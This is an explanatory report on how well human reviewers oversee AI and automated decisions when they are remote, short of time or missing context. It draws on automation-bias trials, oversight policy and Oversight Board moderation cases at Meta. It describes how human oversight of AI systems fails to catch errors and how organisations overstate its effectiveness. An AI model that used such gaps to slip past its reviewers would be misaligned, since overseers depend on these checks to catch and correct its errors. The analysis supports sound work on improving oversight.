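# Oversight quality when reviewers of AI outputs are remote and context-poor

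## What a distant reviewer can and cannot detect

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system produces. Content platforms, hospitals, welfare offices and chatbot makers rely on it. The reviewer often works far from where the output takes effect, handles many cases an hour and sees only a record of each one, such as a post, a transcript, an image or a sound clip. In January 2026, for example, a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote agent in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The agent answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. These details come from a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

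A reviewer can miss an error by passing a wrong output, or raise a false alarm by treating a correct or harmless output as wrong or dangerous. Some of the evidence on how often each happens comes from research that doesn't involve AI, because it also shows how distance or missing context affects human judgment.

### Four conditions that usually come together

People who worry about remote review tend to combine four conditions that can occur separately: physical distance, missing information, short time per case and lack of local knowledge. A radiologist who reads a scan at home with the patient's whole file open is distant but well informed. A reviewer at the next desk may lack many of the facts if the screen shows only one message from a long conversation. Someone with the full file but ten seconds to read it lacks time. A reviewer who half understands a dialect may misjudge a threat that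 any of the writer's neighbours would have recognised.

It is easy to confuse a record that lacks information with a reviewer who lacks local knowledge. It helps to ask whether a different reviewer could have judged the same record correctly. If a speaker of the dialect could have, the record was good enough and the employer gave it to the wrong person. If no reviewer could have, because the meaning depended on something the writer did the day before, the record left out necessary information.

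In practice, the four conditions also cause each other. A camera narrows what a distant reviewer can see. A manager who wants high throughput (many cases per reviewer per hour) has a reason to trim the record to what fits on one screen. Moving review work to another country adds distance and removes local knowledge. A comparison of remote and on-site reviewers therefore usually changes several conditions at once, so each study below comes with a note of which ones it varied.

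### The limit that the record sets

Some errors are visible, meaning that a careful reviewer could detect them from the record alone, while others are context-dependent and can be detected only with facts from outside the record. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task in which overseers search for cues that point to a risk, and must be able to notice those cues to succeed. Inattention, weak motivation and poor training make cues harder to notice, but when an error is context-dependent, the record contains no cue to it.

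This can be put exactly. Call the record x, and let E be the event that the output is wrong. For a given record there is some probability P(E|x) that the output is wrong, given everything the record contains. A reviewer who passes the output errs with probability P(E|x), and one who flags it errs with probability 1 − P(E|x). The best anyone can do is to choose the smaller of the two for each record, so the lowest error rate that any reviewer can reach is

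the average over x of min( P(E|x), 1 − P(E|x) ).

Statisticians call this lowest achievable error rate the Bayes error. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) uses it to ask whether image classifiers still have room to improve, and points out that its formula does not include the classifier. The Bayes error depends only on how far the evidence separates the two classes, so it limits a person as much as a neural network. It is low for natural images and tends to be higher for medical ones, where, as Ishida and colleagues note, even trained technologists can disagree about the right label.

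If three in ten outputs with a certain kind of record are wrong, a reviewer who sees only the record does best by passing them all, and is wrong three times in ten. More time, skill or local knowledge can bring a reviewer closer to that minimum error rate, but only more information can lower it.

The formula treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, but they rarely are. If a missed error is nineteen times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should flag anything with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. This reduces missed errors but adds false alarms, because the record is no more informative than before. If the reviewer is allowed to escalate the case to someone with more information, time or authority, that is a better option because it can change what is known about the case.

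### A thousand outputs

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong. Thirty of the errors are visible, and the other 20 are context-dependent, with records that look just like those of correct outputs. A good reviewer catches 27 of the visible errors (90%) and raises no false alarms. A quality team then carefully re-examines the same records and finds all 30 visible errors.

| | Outputs | Reviewer flags | Quality team knows of |
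|---|---|---|---|
| Visible errors | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Context-dependent errors | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct outputs | 950 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of errors caught | | 27 of 50 (54%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |

The true detection rate is 54%, but the quality team reports 90%, even though it has done its job properly. The reported rate is too high because the team built its reference standard (the judgment or later fact against which it scores the reviewer) from the same record that misled the reviewer.

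In the same example, adding context to the records helps more than perfect attention. A flawless reader would find 30 of the 50 errors, or 60%, which is only three more per thousand outputs than a reviewer who catches 90% of the visible errors. If the organisation instead added a field that made ten of the twenty context-dependent errors visible, the 90% reviewer would catch 36 of 50, or 72%. Flagging more records on suspicion is a poor substitute. Without the added field, the 970 records that show no error look alike, and about 2% of them belong to wrong outputs. To catch those twenty errors, a reviewer would have to flag all 970 records and raise 950 false alarms.

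Overall accuracy can also mislead as a headline figure. The reviewer gets 977 of 1,000 decisions right, but someone who approved everything without reading it would get 950 right.

Inter-rater agreement, the rate at which two reviewers of the same record reach the same judgment, can show that reviewers read a record in the same way but not that the record contained what they needed. Organisations often offer it as evidence of quality. If a second reviewer of equal skill independently checks the thousand records, the two agree on all 970 without a visible error. They also agree on an expected 82% of the 30 visible errors, which they either both catch or both miss, so they agree on about 995 records in total. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, is about 0.90, which most researchers would call excellent. Yet these agreements include all twenty context-dependent errors,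 which both reviewers miss.

Adding more reviewers does not solve this problem. Ishida and colleagues estimate the Bayes error by asking many labellers about each item and treating the share who choose an answer as the probability of that answer. The method works only if labellers choose each answer about as often as it is correct. A hundred sensible reviewers who see one of the 970 look-alike records will all approve it, so the estimated chance of error is zero when the real chance is 2%. Disagreement among reviewers can reveal that a record is ambiguous, but not that it has misled them all in the same way.

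### Why more information should help, and why it sometimes hurts

The obvious remedy is to show reviewers more, and a classical theorem supports it. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one source of information more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a statistician using the first could match any pattern of losses attainable with the second. He linked this definition to a more concrete test, which is whether someone with the first source could produce the second by adding noise or removing detail. If so, the first source is at least as good for every decision problem.

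In 1951, Blackwell proved the converse only for questions with two possible answers. Other mathematicians then extended it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed the limit on outcomes. He added that for questions with two possible answers, one can state the whole comparison in terms of the two kinds of error. "Is this output wrong?" is such a question, so one record is at least as informative as another, in Blackwell's sense, if it allows a rate of missed errors at least as low for any rate of false alarms the reviewer will accept.

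An ideal decision-maker never does worse with a whole conversation than with a single message from it, because she can ignore the rest. However, this ranking does not cover every pair of information sources. A nurse at the bedside sees the patient's colour and breathing, while a doctor two hundred miles away may have ten years of test results that the nurse has never seen. Neither can work out the other's evidence from their own, so the theorem does not determine which of them will judge better, and the person on the spot is not necessarily better informed.

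The guarantee also applies only to an ideal reasoner, who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and then takes the best action. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that it fails for decision rules that fall short of this, because better data can push such a rule towards beliefs at which it errs. A small example in Whitmeyer's *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) is easy to adapt to review. Half of all outputs are wrong. Blocking a wrong output earns 20 points, blocking a correct one loses 30, and letting an output through scores zero, so blocking is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 60%. With no further information, the reviewer blocks nothing and scores zero.

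Reviewers now also see a warning cue. Every output without the cue is correct, and the chance of error in outputs with it is 56.25%, up from 50%. An ideal reviewer still blocks nothing. A reviewer who overreacts and reads the cue as a 62.5% chance of error blocks every output that carries it, losing nearly two points on each. This reviewer would have done better without the cue, even though it was genuine evidence.

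Underreaction does less damage. Whitmeyer, drawing on earlier work, explains that people who move only part of the way towards the correct belief never do worse with some information than with none, though adding to the information they already have can still make them do worse. A finer signal may split one strong clue into a very strong one and a weak one, and the underreacting reviewer fails to act on the weak one. With the same payoffs, one such refinement lowers the average score from 5 points to about 4.6.

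Laboratory experiments find related failures in real people. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* reviews the dilution effect, in which adding weak supporting evidence to strong evidence makes people less confident in the conclusion, as though they averaged the evidence when they should have added it up. Irrelevant material can also do harm. *The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making* reports an experiment in which people discriminated about equally well at the two lowest proportions of uninformative content, and progressively worse as the proportion rose further.

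Fuller records can still help reviewers, depending on what they add. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the information given to professional radiologists. Contextual information that the AI lacked improved their performance, but the AI's predictions did not, on average. Designers of review screens should therefore add facts that help distinguish right outputs from wrong ones, and be wary of simply adding more information.

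### Deference is a different failure

A reviewer can also approve an error that the record plainly shows, simply because a machine gave the answer. This is called deference, or automation bias. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) distinguishes two forms. In one, people fail to act because the system raised no alert. In the other, they follow the system's wrong advice despite contrary evidence. Green cites London police officers who judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

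Reviewers may approve a wrong output because they defer to the machine or because they lack context, and an organisation's logs look the same in both cases. To tell the two apart, the organisation can show reviewers the same record without the machine's answer. If they now reach the right answer, they had been deferring. If they still get it wrong, the record lacks the necessary fact, or the reviewers lack the time or skill to read it properly.

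Frequent approval alone does not prove whether a reviewer is exercising judgment or rubber-stamping. Green reports that several policy documents advise treating a decision as fully automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. In the example of the thousand outputs, a reviewer who reads the record flawlessly approves 970. That reviewer would look like a rubber stamp under such a rule, despite exercising as much judgment as the record allows.

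Studies of radiologists have found both too much and too little reliance on AI. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (European Data Protection Supervisor, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with a category suggested by an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. They could see the images throughout, so missing information probably doesn't explain the drop. In contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information. Deference to AI is common but not universal, and findings about one system and one group of reviewers may not apply to others.

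A randomised trial of 48 physicians tested whether reviewers notice when an AI becomes less reliable (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, 13 November 2026; summarised in Neely, 2026, *A human in the loop is not a control*). The physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI, whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) said without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

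These scores fit partial deference better than blind obedience. A physician who copied the AI every time would have scored 90% in the first block and 0% in the last. The actual scores fell between those extremes, and the physicians overruled the AI too often when it was accurate and not often enough when it was useless. The last block is also hard to interpret because the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues there as well. A physician who erred there may have trusted the AI or the wrong part of a contradictory record.

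The trial also tested a popular remedy, cognitive forcing, which requires reviewers to commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's. Green had listed it in 2022 among the more promising ways to improve human-AI collaboration. In this trial it did not improve performance, and in the final block the group that judged first scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The trial used a laboratory task on one diagnostic skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do. The trial varied the AI's reliability and the order of judgment, and did not set out to test the effects of distance, time or local knowledge. It does show that qualified people may not use evidence even when they have it in front of them.

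Neely recommends planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. This is a good test of deference and attention, but it tests for missing context only if some of the planted errors are ones that the record does not reveal. An organisation that plants only errors its own staff could spot on the screen will get the 90% catch rate of the worked example and learn nothing about the other twenty errors, which the record does not reveal.

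### What law and policy ask of reviewers

Legislators have mostly assumed that a person in the process will catch the machine's mistakes. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world on the oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen stress that a human must keep discretion over the result. Seven go further and require the human's part to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines the word precisely, but Green finds three components in them. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to overrule the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the information relevant to the decision instead of relying on the algorithm's answer.

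Even a conscientious reviewer cannot meet that last demand without enough context. Green argues more broadly that people, including experts, cannot reliably perform any of these functions. They tend to overrule algorithms in the wrong cases, explanations can increase their trust in bad advice, and automation bias persists after training. In his view, oversight rules therefore give false comfort and shift the blame for a faulty system from the agency that bought it to the clerk who operates it. Most of the research Green cites is about how people use algorithmic advice, and much less is about information missing from their screens, so missing context adds to the difficulties he describes.

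Before a public agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee the system. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. This approach would suit the problem of missing context fairly well, provided the experiments used real records and scored reviewers against what later turned out to be true.

The EDPS is less pessimistic about individual reviewers but sets several conditions for their oversight. It adopts four from Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The system must give the operator a means to intervene, and the operator must have the relevant information, real agency to overrule the system, and "fitting intentions", which means actually trying to reduce the risk to the people affected. The EDPS adds decent working conditions and enough time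 per case. It also warns against using oversight to justify deploying a defective system.

One of its examples shows how formal authority to overrule an algorithm can be ineffective. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices sorted job seekers with a profiling algorithm that advisers could overrule. But the advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance, some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides, and the system presented its results in a form that was hard to check against the individual case.

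Articles 14 and 26(2) of the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, interprets this as oversight by qualified staff who have the authority and technical means to adapt or switch off a system, and who judge its recommendations within the full clinical context. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, which lists knowledge of the system, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene. The list has no separate item for facts about the patient, although a clinician could have everything on it and still approve a drug without knowing about the patient's allergy.

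Even a reviewer with plenty of time and authority needs something to judge against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a case from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which an AI picks candidates for job interviews. Its provider has set a minimum selection rate for minority groups relative to the best-performing group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system invites three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which counts as unfair under the provider's threshold. But the gap is one person, and the rates contain no information about the content of the twenty applications. The paper examines whether the deployer's overseer is legally bound by the provider's definition of unfairness or may use their own judgment, which would require seeing the applications.

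## Social media posts reviewed far from where they were written

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moderates hundreds of millions of posts every month. Machines now make most moderation decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), but people still judge many harder cases, often from another continent. The Board is an independent body that hears users' appeals against Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its wider recommendations do not. The Board publishes detailed findings, which sometimes show what a reviewer had on the screen when making a mistake. In post moderation, a false alarm means removing a post that Meta's rules allow, and a missed error means leaving up one that they forbid.

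### From flag to final decision

A post comes up for review when a user reports it or when a classifier, a program trained to recognise rule-breaking content, flags it. Meta can remove the post automatically if the classifier rates it as likely enough to break the rules. Less certain cases join a queue for human review.

Some moderation errors happen because no reviewer ever sees the post. The Oversight Board's *Image of gender based violence* (2024) concerns a post in which a woman's face was clearly visible. A user reported it three times in February 2023. Nobody looked at it within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed the report, and the post stayed up for nearly two years without human review. Meta did not agree that the post broke its rules until the Board took the case.

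When a post reaches a person, the first reviewer works at what Meta calls the "at-scale" level, often for an outside firm. One is Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The reviewer looks at the flagged item in an internal tool, which may show only part of the post, and chooses the rule it breaks, if any. Meta doesn't ask for written reasons. If the reviewer finds a violation, Meta removes the item and may add a strike to the user's account, which can lead to restrictions such as a ban on live video.

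The Board's decisions give little detail about how long a reviewer has for each post, but the number of posts explains the time pressure. In the first quarter of 2023, Meta removed or put warning screens on 20.1 million posts under its violence and incitement policy alone. If people had made all those decisions, an extra ten seconds per post would have added about 56,000 hours of work.

The work can also be distressing and badly paid. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, recalls that Meta outsourced moderation to Kenya through the firm Sama, which critics called a "sweatshop" over its treatment of poorly paid staff. Moderation has long depended on underpaid workers and "outsourced trauma", according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article from the civil-society network APC. These accounts concern workers' welfare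 and do not measure accuracy, though tired or distressed people may well read less carefully.

A user who loses a post can appeal to a second reviewer. Meta generally requires two reviews to overturn a removal, so if the second reviewer would restore the post, a third has to agree. The Oversight Board's *United States posts discussing abortion* (2023) includes a post that stayed down because the third reviewer agreed with the first. Suppose each appeal reviewer independently recognises a harmless post 80% of the time. Only 64% of wrongly removed posts (0.8 × 0.8) would then be restored on appeal, compared with 80% if one favourable review were enough. But the requirement also reduces the chance of restoring harmful posts. If each reviewer wrongly clears a harmful post 20% of the time, both will do so only 4% of the time.

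A post may also never get its second favourable review. In both cases in the Oversight Board's *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025), the first appeal reviewer found the post harmless, but the images did not load for the next reviewer, and Meta let both removals stand.

Meta has another queue, called High-Impact False Positive Override (HIPO), for posts that were probably removed by mistake. The Oversight Board explained in *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) that software ranks removed posts by factors such as the sensitivity of the topic, the expected audience and the probability of a mistake. Reviewers then check as many as they have time for. Some accounts get stronger protection through a programme called cross-check, in which Meta's own employees look at their posts before anyone can remove them.

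An at-scale reviewer can escalate a post to Meta's specialists, which Meta encourages when the reviewer is in doubt or when potentially harmful content is "trending". According to the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon*, specialists may assess the writer's intent and are better equipped to consider context. Rules that need outside information depend on escalation. For example, Meta forbids veiled threats, but under its policy they require "additional context to enforce", since an allusion to a past massacre may look harmless to someone who has never heard of it. Meta's policy staff can also remove a post that breaks the "spirit" of a rule but not its letter.

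### Why Meta prefers literal rules

Meta tells at-scale reviewers to apply the letter of its policies and not to guess what a writer meant. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* quotes Meta's explanation that "divining intent for hate speech invites subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement". Meta has also argued that such rules are easier to apply at scale.

There is a serious argument for judging posts by literal rules rather than by intent. Reviewers have different politics, religions and senses of humour, and two users who post the same words can reasonably expect the same treatment. Reviewers who consider intent may give the benefit of the doubt mainly to people they agree with. They can't question the writer, and someone who posts a slur in earnest can always claim to have been joking. Literal rules are also easier to teach and to audit. If a record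 contains no evidence of intent, guessing at it only adds noise.

The argument is weaker when the record contains such evidence. Meta partly accepts this and lets reviewers consider intent when it is "clear on the face of the content". Its example is a user who writes that they denounce a slur. The Board answered that people often make their intent clear in less formulaic ways, through art or the post as a whole.

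Reading posts literally can lead reviewers to remove harmless posts and leave up hateful ones. Some of Meta's exceptions depend on intent, such as those for people who use a slur to condemn prejudice or who report on a terrorist group. Under its policy on dangerous organisations, Meta removes a post by default if the intent is unclear, so a reviewer who isn't allowed to infer intent will remove some harmless posts. The same restriction leads the reviewer to leave up hateful posts that make their point by allusion. In both situations, reviewers may agree with each other almost perfectly even though their decisions are wrong.

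### A poem with seven images missing

In January 2025, days before protests against Argentina's president, Javier Milei, an Instagram user posted a poem as a carousel, a single post made up of eight images of text. The poem criticised the government and the indifference of people who would not protest. The second image contained two slurs, one for gay men and one for trans women, in a list of people affected by the political situation. A classifier flagged that image, and a reviewer who could not see the other seven removed it as hateful. A second reviewer upheld the decision.

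This was a false alarm that occurred because the review lacked context from the rest of the post. Meta held all the necessary text, but the review tool left most of it out. The Board considered it "virtually impossible" to recognise the permitted use of the slurs from one image. Meta's policy experts restored it after reading all eight. The fourth image, which contained one of the same slurs, stayed up throughout because the classifier had not flagged it.

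The poem might still have been removed even if reviewers had seen all of it. The Board found that Meta's guidance on intent would have been enough to cause a wrong decision, because the poet condemned the situation through artistic language and political references. The missing context and the flawed guidance made each other's effects worse.

The eating-disorder cases also show that seeing more of a post does not always prevent a mistaken removal. One user posted a carousel of photographs with a caption about their own experience and their gratitude for support. The reviewer could see every image but still removed the post for promoting eating disorders. In the other case, the reviewer saw only the third image of a carousel, which advised people not to guess someone's clothing size. The Board found it hard to understand how anyone could object to that image even in isolation. Both removals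 were false alarms, and both look like errors the reviewer could have recognized from the material shown. Because the two posts differed, the cases cannot show how much seeing the full carousel helps on average.

The Oversight Board asked Meta to let reviewers see every image in a carousel, even when only one is under review. Meta was still "assessing feasibility" in its *Poem About Political Protests in Argentina* (2025), last updated that November. It argued that reviewers can judge many images without seeing the rest, and that showing the whole carousel would take longer and could cause backlogs. It might therefore show full carousels only to teams that specialise in context.

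The total extra review time depends on how many posts need it. If carousels were a tenth of the queue and took three times as long to review in full, total review time would rise by 20%. It would rise much less if reviewers opened the other images only when an exception might apply, as with slurs. Similar mistakes continued. In September 2025, a user in Brazil posted a carousel honouring lesbian relationships, and Meta removed one image, although the slur appeared in two of the others. Meta restored it after the Oversight Board raised the case.

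### Six wrong decisions about a figure of speech

The three abortion posts were short, and their text was complete. Users in the United States published them in March 2023, and each writer attributed violent words to an opponent. One, who opposed abortion, mocked the other side's reasoning with the line "So we'll just kill you instead". The other two criticised a South Carolina bill that would have made people who have abortions eligible for the death penalty. One of them described the bill's supporters as "so pro-life we'll kill you dead if you get an abortion".

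A classifier flagged the posts with low confidence, and six of the seven people who reviewed them found a death threat. None of the reviewers was in the United States. Four were in the Asia Pacific region and three were in Central and South Asia. Meta later accepted that all three removals were mistakes.

The Board did not consider any of the posts ambiguous, which suggests that these were visible errors. It offered three possible explanations: the reviewers did not understand the language or politics of the American debate, they lacked guidance (Meta had none specifically on abortion under this policy), or these were a few unavoidable mistakes among millions of decisions. After an internal analysis, Meta attributed the mistakes to "human review error", but it didn't know why the reviewers erred because they do not record their reasons. If their screens showed that a classifier had flagged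 the posts, they may also have deferred to it.

Reviewers' distance from the United States is therefore a plausible but unproven cause. Meta could test it by giving the same posts, with the same rules and time limit, to reviewers who follow American politics. If they did much better, local knowledge would be the likely explanation. If they made the same mistakes, the rules or the pace of work would be a more likely explanation.

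Loosening the rule could endanger abortion providers, judges and activists, who receive real threats. Meta told the Board that this danger justifies a cautious policy, and the Board agreed that allowing more violent rhetoric without studying the effects could be disastrous. But the Board also wanted evidence that Meta's reviewers could tell a threat from a caricature, and Meta had not provided enough.

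### Reviewers who knew the language

Meta has told the Board that it assigns reviewers to markets according to their language skills and knowledge of the culture. The abortion posts show the limits of this for English, which people read all over the world. In two other cases, one in Urdu and one in Croatian, reviewers who spoke the language still made the wrong decision.

In January 2022, a large Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, posted on Facebook that a Taliban spokesman had announced the reopening of schools for women and girls. A user started to report the post but didn't finish. The unfinished report still sent the post to a classifier, which passed it on for human review. The same day, an Urdu-speaking reviewer judged that it praised a terrorist organisation and removed it. A second Urdu speaker upheld the removal on appeal. Meta penalised both the newspaper's page and the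 administrator who had posted the story.

This was another false alarm, because Meta allows people to report on terrorist groups. The reviewers knew the language but lacked a workable rule. Their instructions did not define reporting, and they defined praise as anything that "makes people think more positively about" a banned group, which could include almost any good news about it. The Board said it understood why the reviewers had read the post as praise. They arguably applied their instructions correctly, even though the decision was wrong under Meta's policy as a whole.

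The post later entered the HIPO queue for likely false alarms, which was short of Urdu speakers. In mid-2022 Meta had assigned the queue fewer than 50 reviewers for Urdu, a language with about 230 million speakers, and all of them also had other work. The software gave the post too low a priority, and nobody reviewed it. The newspaper's page had also lost its earlier cross-check protection, and the Board thought the post would probably have stayed up if the page had been on the current list. It asked Meta to narrow the definition of praise, clarify the exception for reporting and add HIPO reviewers in every language.

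In the Croatian case, reviewers missed a hateful post. In December 2021, a Facebook page posted an edited Disney cartoon of the Pied Piper in which rats overrun the city of Knin. A piper from the village of Čavoglave leads them into a tractor, and they disappear forever. Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state until Croatian forces retook it in 1995 in Operation Storm, and some Serbs fled on tractors. Čavoglave is known for a singer whose band celebrated that campaign in an anti-Serb song. The cartoon portrayed Serbs as vermin and celebrated their expulsion, but a viewer without local knowledge might see it as an odd children's film.

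Users reported the cartoon 397 times. Croatian-speaking reviewers decided about 40 times, by Meta's count, that it broke no rule, and none of them escalated it. The Oversight Board and Meta eventually agreed that it was hate speech.

Not knowing the local history is unlikely to explain this many identical decisions. Comments under the post show that ordinary viewers understood the reference, and many Croatian speakers would have recognised the city and the tractor. If each review had even a one-in-ten chance of ending in removal, independent of the others, 40 clearances in a row would happen only about 1.5% of the time. The Board inferred that the decisions had a shared cause: reviewers thought the rule required an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats, so they did not think they could act on the cartoon even if they knew what it meant.

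Meta's specialists were also unsure. When the Board took up the case, the specialists first decided that the video violated only the spirit of the hate-speech policy, and later that it violated the letter too. The Board also found that the video contained a violent threat, which Meta disputed. More context made clear what the cartoon referred to, but how the rules applied to it remained unsettled.

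Repeated review also made the mistake harder to correct. Once human reviewers have cleared a post a certain number of times, Meta's software automatically rejects further reports. This saves work when the reviewers are right, but when several have misread the same rule, it prevents another review. The Board suspected that the automatic rejections may also have stopped reviewers from noticing that the cartoon was "trending" and needed escalation.

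Reviewers therefore need local knowledge as well as the language of a post. A Spanish speaker from outside Argentina might recognize the slurs in the poem without knowing that activists there have reclaimed them. The Board considers both kinds of knowledge indispensable, but reviewers also need rules that let them use what they know.

### Why these cases give no error rate

The Oversight Board chooses its cases from decisions that users appeal or Meta refers. It looks for posts that raise difficult or recurring problems, so mistakes are far more common among its cases than among Meta's decisions in general.

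The Board's results are weak evidence of the overall error rate. Suppose that 91% of the decisions it examined were wrong. The overall error rate could be 1% if wrong decisions were 1,000 times as likely as right ones to reach the Board, or 10% if they were 90 times as likely.

Meta's totals cover far more posts but are also incomplete. Meta removed or covered 20.1 million posts for violence and incitement in early 2023 and later restored about 411,000 of them, or 2%. The share was 2.5% on Facebook and 1.2% on Instagram. These figures include decisions by software, so they do not isolate the reviewers' mistakes. They also exclude wrongful removals that users never appealed and those that reviewers upheld, as happened with all three abortion posts. Harmful posts that nobody identified are not counted either.

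A random sample would give a better estimate of the error rate, provided the people checking it saw whole posts and knew the local politics. Otherwise they would repeat the original reviewers' mistakes. The Board suggested that Meta share data on, for example, 500 Facebook posts and 500 Instagram posts in English from American users. If 5% of the decisions in a random sample of 500 were wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between about 3% and 7%.

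The Board has also asked Meta to publish error rates by country and language. Meta instead gave the Board a confidential summary of enforcement data. When the Board asked for regular checks of reviewer accuracy, Meta pointed to its counts of removed and restored posts. In November 2025 the Board found that neither response did what it had asked. Without error rates for each language, a low average could hide a high rate in one of them.

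### Fewer human reviewers in 2026

Some of the Board's cases have led to changes in Meta's software. After Instagram removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer, Meta improved its detection of text that signals a medical purpose. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that software would previously have removed, although the figure does not show how many the reviewers judged correctly.

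In March 2026, Meta announced that it would introduce more advanced AI enforcement over the next few years (Meta, 2026). The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Meta planned to rely less on outside firms but would still have people review some content. Human experts would continue to train and evaluate the systems and make high-impact decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation*.

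By June, language models had taken over about half of the requests that would have gone to Meta's human reviewers, according to a Financial Times report summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Appeals still usually went to people. Meta aimed to replace more than 90% of human review for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

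In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that moderation now relied on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). The employees also said that the AI systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that it had become harder to find someone who could correct a mistake. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

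Both accounts could be true. Suppose human reviewers get 10% of posts wrong in every language, while an AI gets 8% wrong in English and 15% wrong in other languages. If 90% of posts are in English, the AI's overall error rate is 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the human rate, but users who write in other languages face 50% more mistakes than they did with human reviewers. Only results for each language could show whether anything like this is happening at Meta.

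*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The rise could reflect more wrongful removals, more justified ones, or more people reporting their cases to the group.

AI could still correct some of the failures the Board found. In 2023 the Board suggested that machine learning might prevent simple mistakes like those in the abortion cases. A language model could also read all eight images of a poem without adding much to a human backlog, which weakens Meta's main objection to showing the whole post. The Board has urged Meta to build automated tools that consider posts as a whole. If Meta builds them but doesn't change what its human reviewers are shown, the person reviewing an appeal may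 be shown less of the post than the tool that removed it was given.

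## Labelling comments as toxic without the conversation

The case of the Argentine poem can't show how much the missing images alone mattered, because Meta's guidance on intent was also flawed. Researchers who study abusive language have run cleaner tests, in which annotators (people paid to label text) judge the same comments with and without the earlier part of the conversation. The instructions stay about the same, so any consistent difference between the two sets of labels should come mostly from what the annotators were shown.

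The annotators in the experiments below were not checking an AI's decisions, and people wrote the comments in all but one experiment. The experiments also have no independent standard for whether a comment is toxic. Most of the researchers treat the label given with context as the better one, which is reasonable, though annotators can skip the context or judge a harmless reply too harshly because an earlier comment was nasty.

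### Wikipedia comments with and without the parent

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to judge 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. They defined a toxic comment as one rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. One group of 23 workers saw only the comments. A separate group of 19 also saw the discussion's title and the "parent", the comment just before it in the thread. Three people from each group judged each comment, and the researchers rounded each group's average to toxic or non-toxic.

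The annotators labelled 11 comments toxic without context (4.4%) and 16 with it (6.4%). Nine labels changed to toxic and four to non-toxic, which together make up 5.2% of all labels. The paper's examples show how context could make a comment seem more or less toxic. "Great argument!" looks friendly alone but sarcastic after a comment that calls someone stupid. Another editor's blunt question about anti-gay readings of an emblem seemed toxic only to people who had not seen the remark it answered.

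Thirteen changes are too few to rule out chance. If context were equally likely to push a label either way, nine or more of the 13 would still move towards toxic about 13% of the time. One small group of annotators might also have been stricter than the other. The rise is more credible because a second dataset also shows it. Annotators labelled 59 of 10,000 random comments (0.6%) toxic without context, and 151 of another 10,000 (1.5%) with it.

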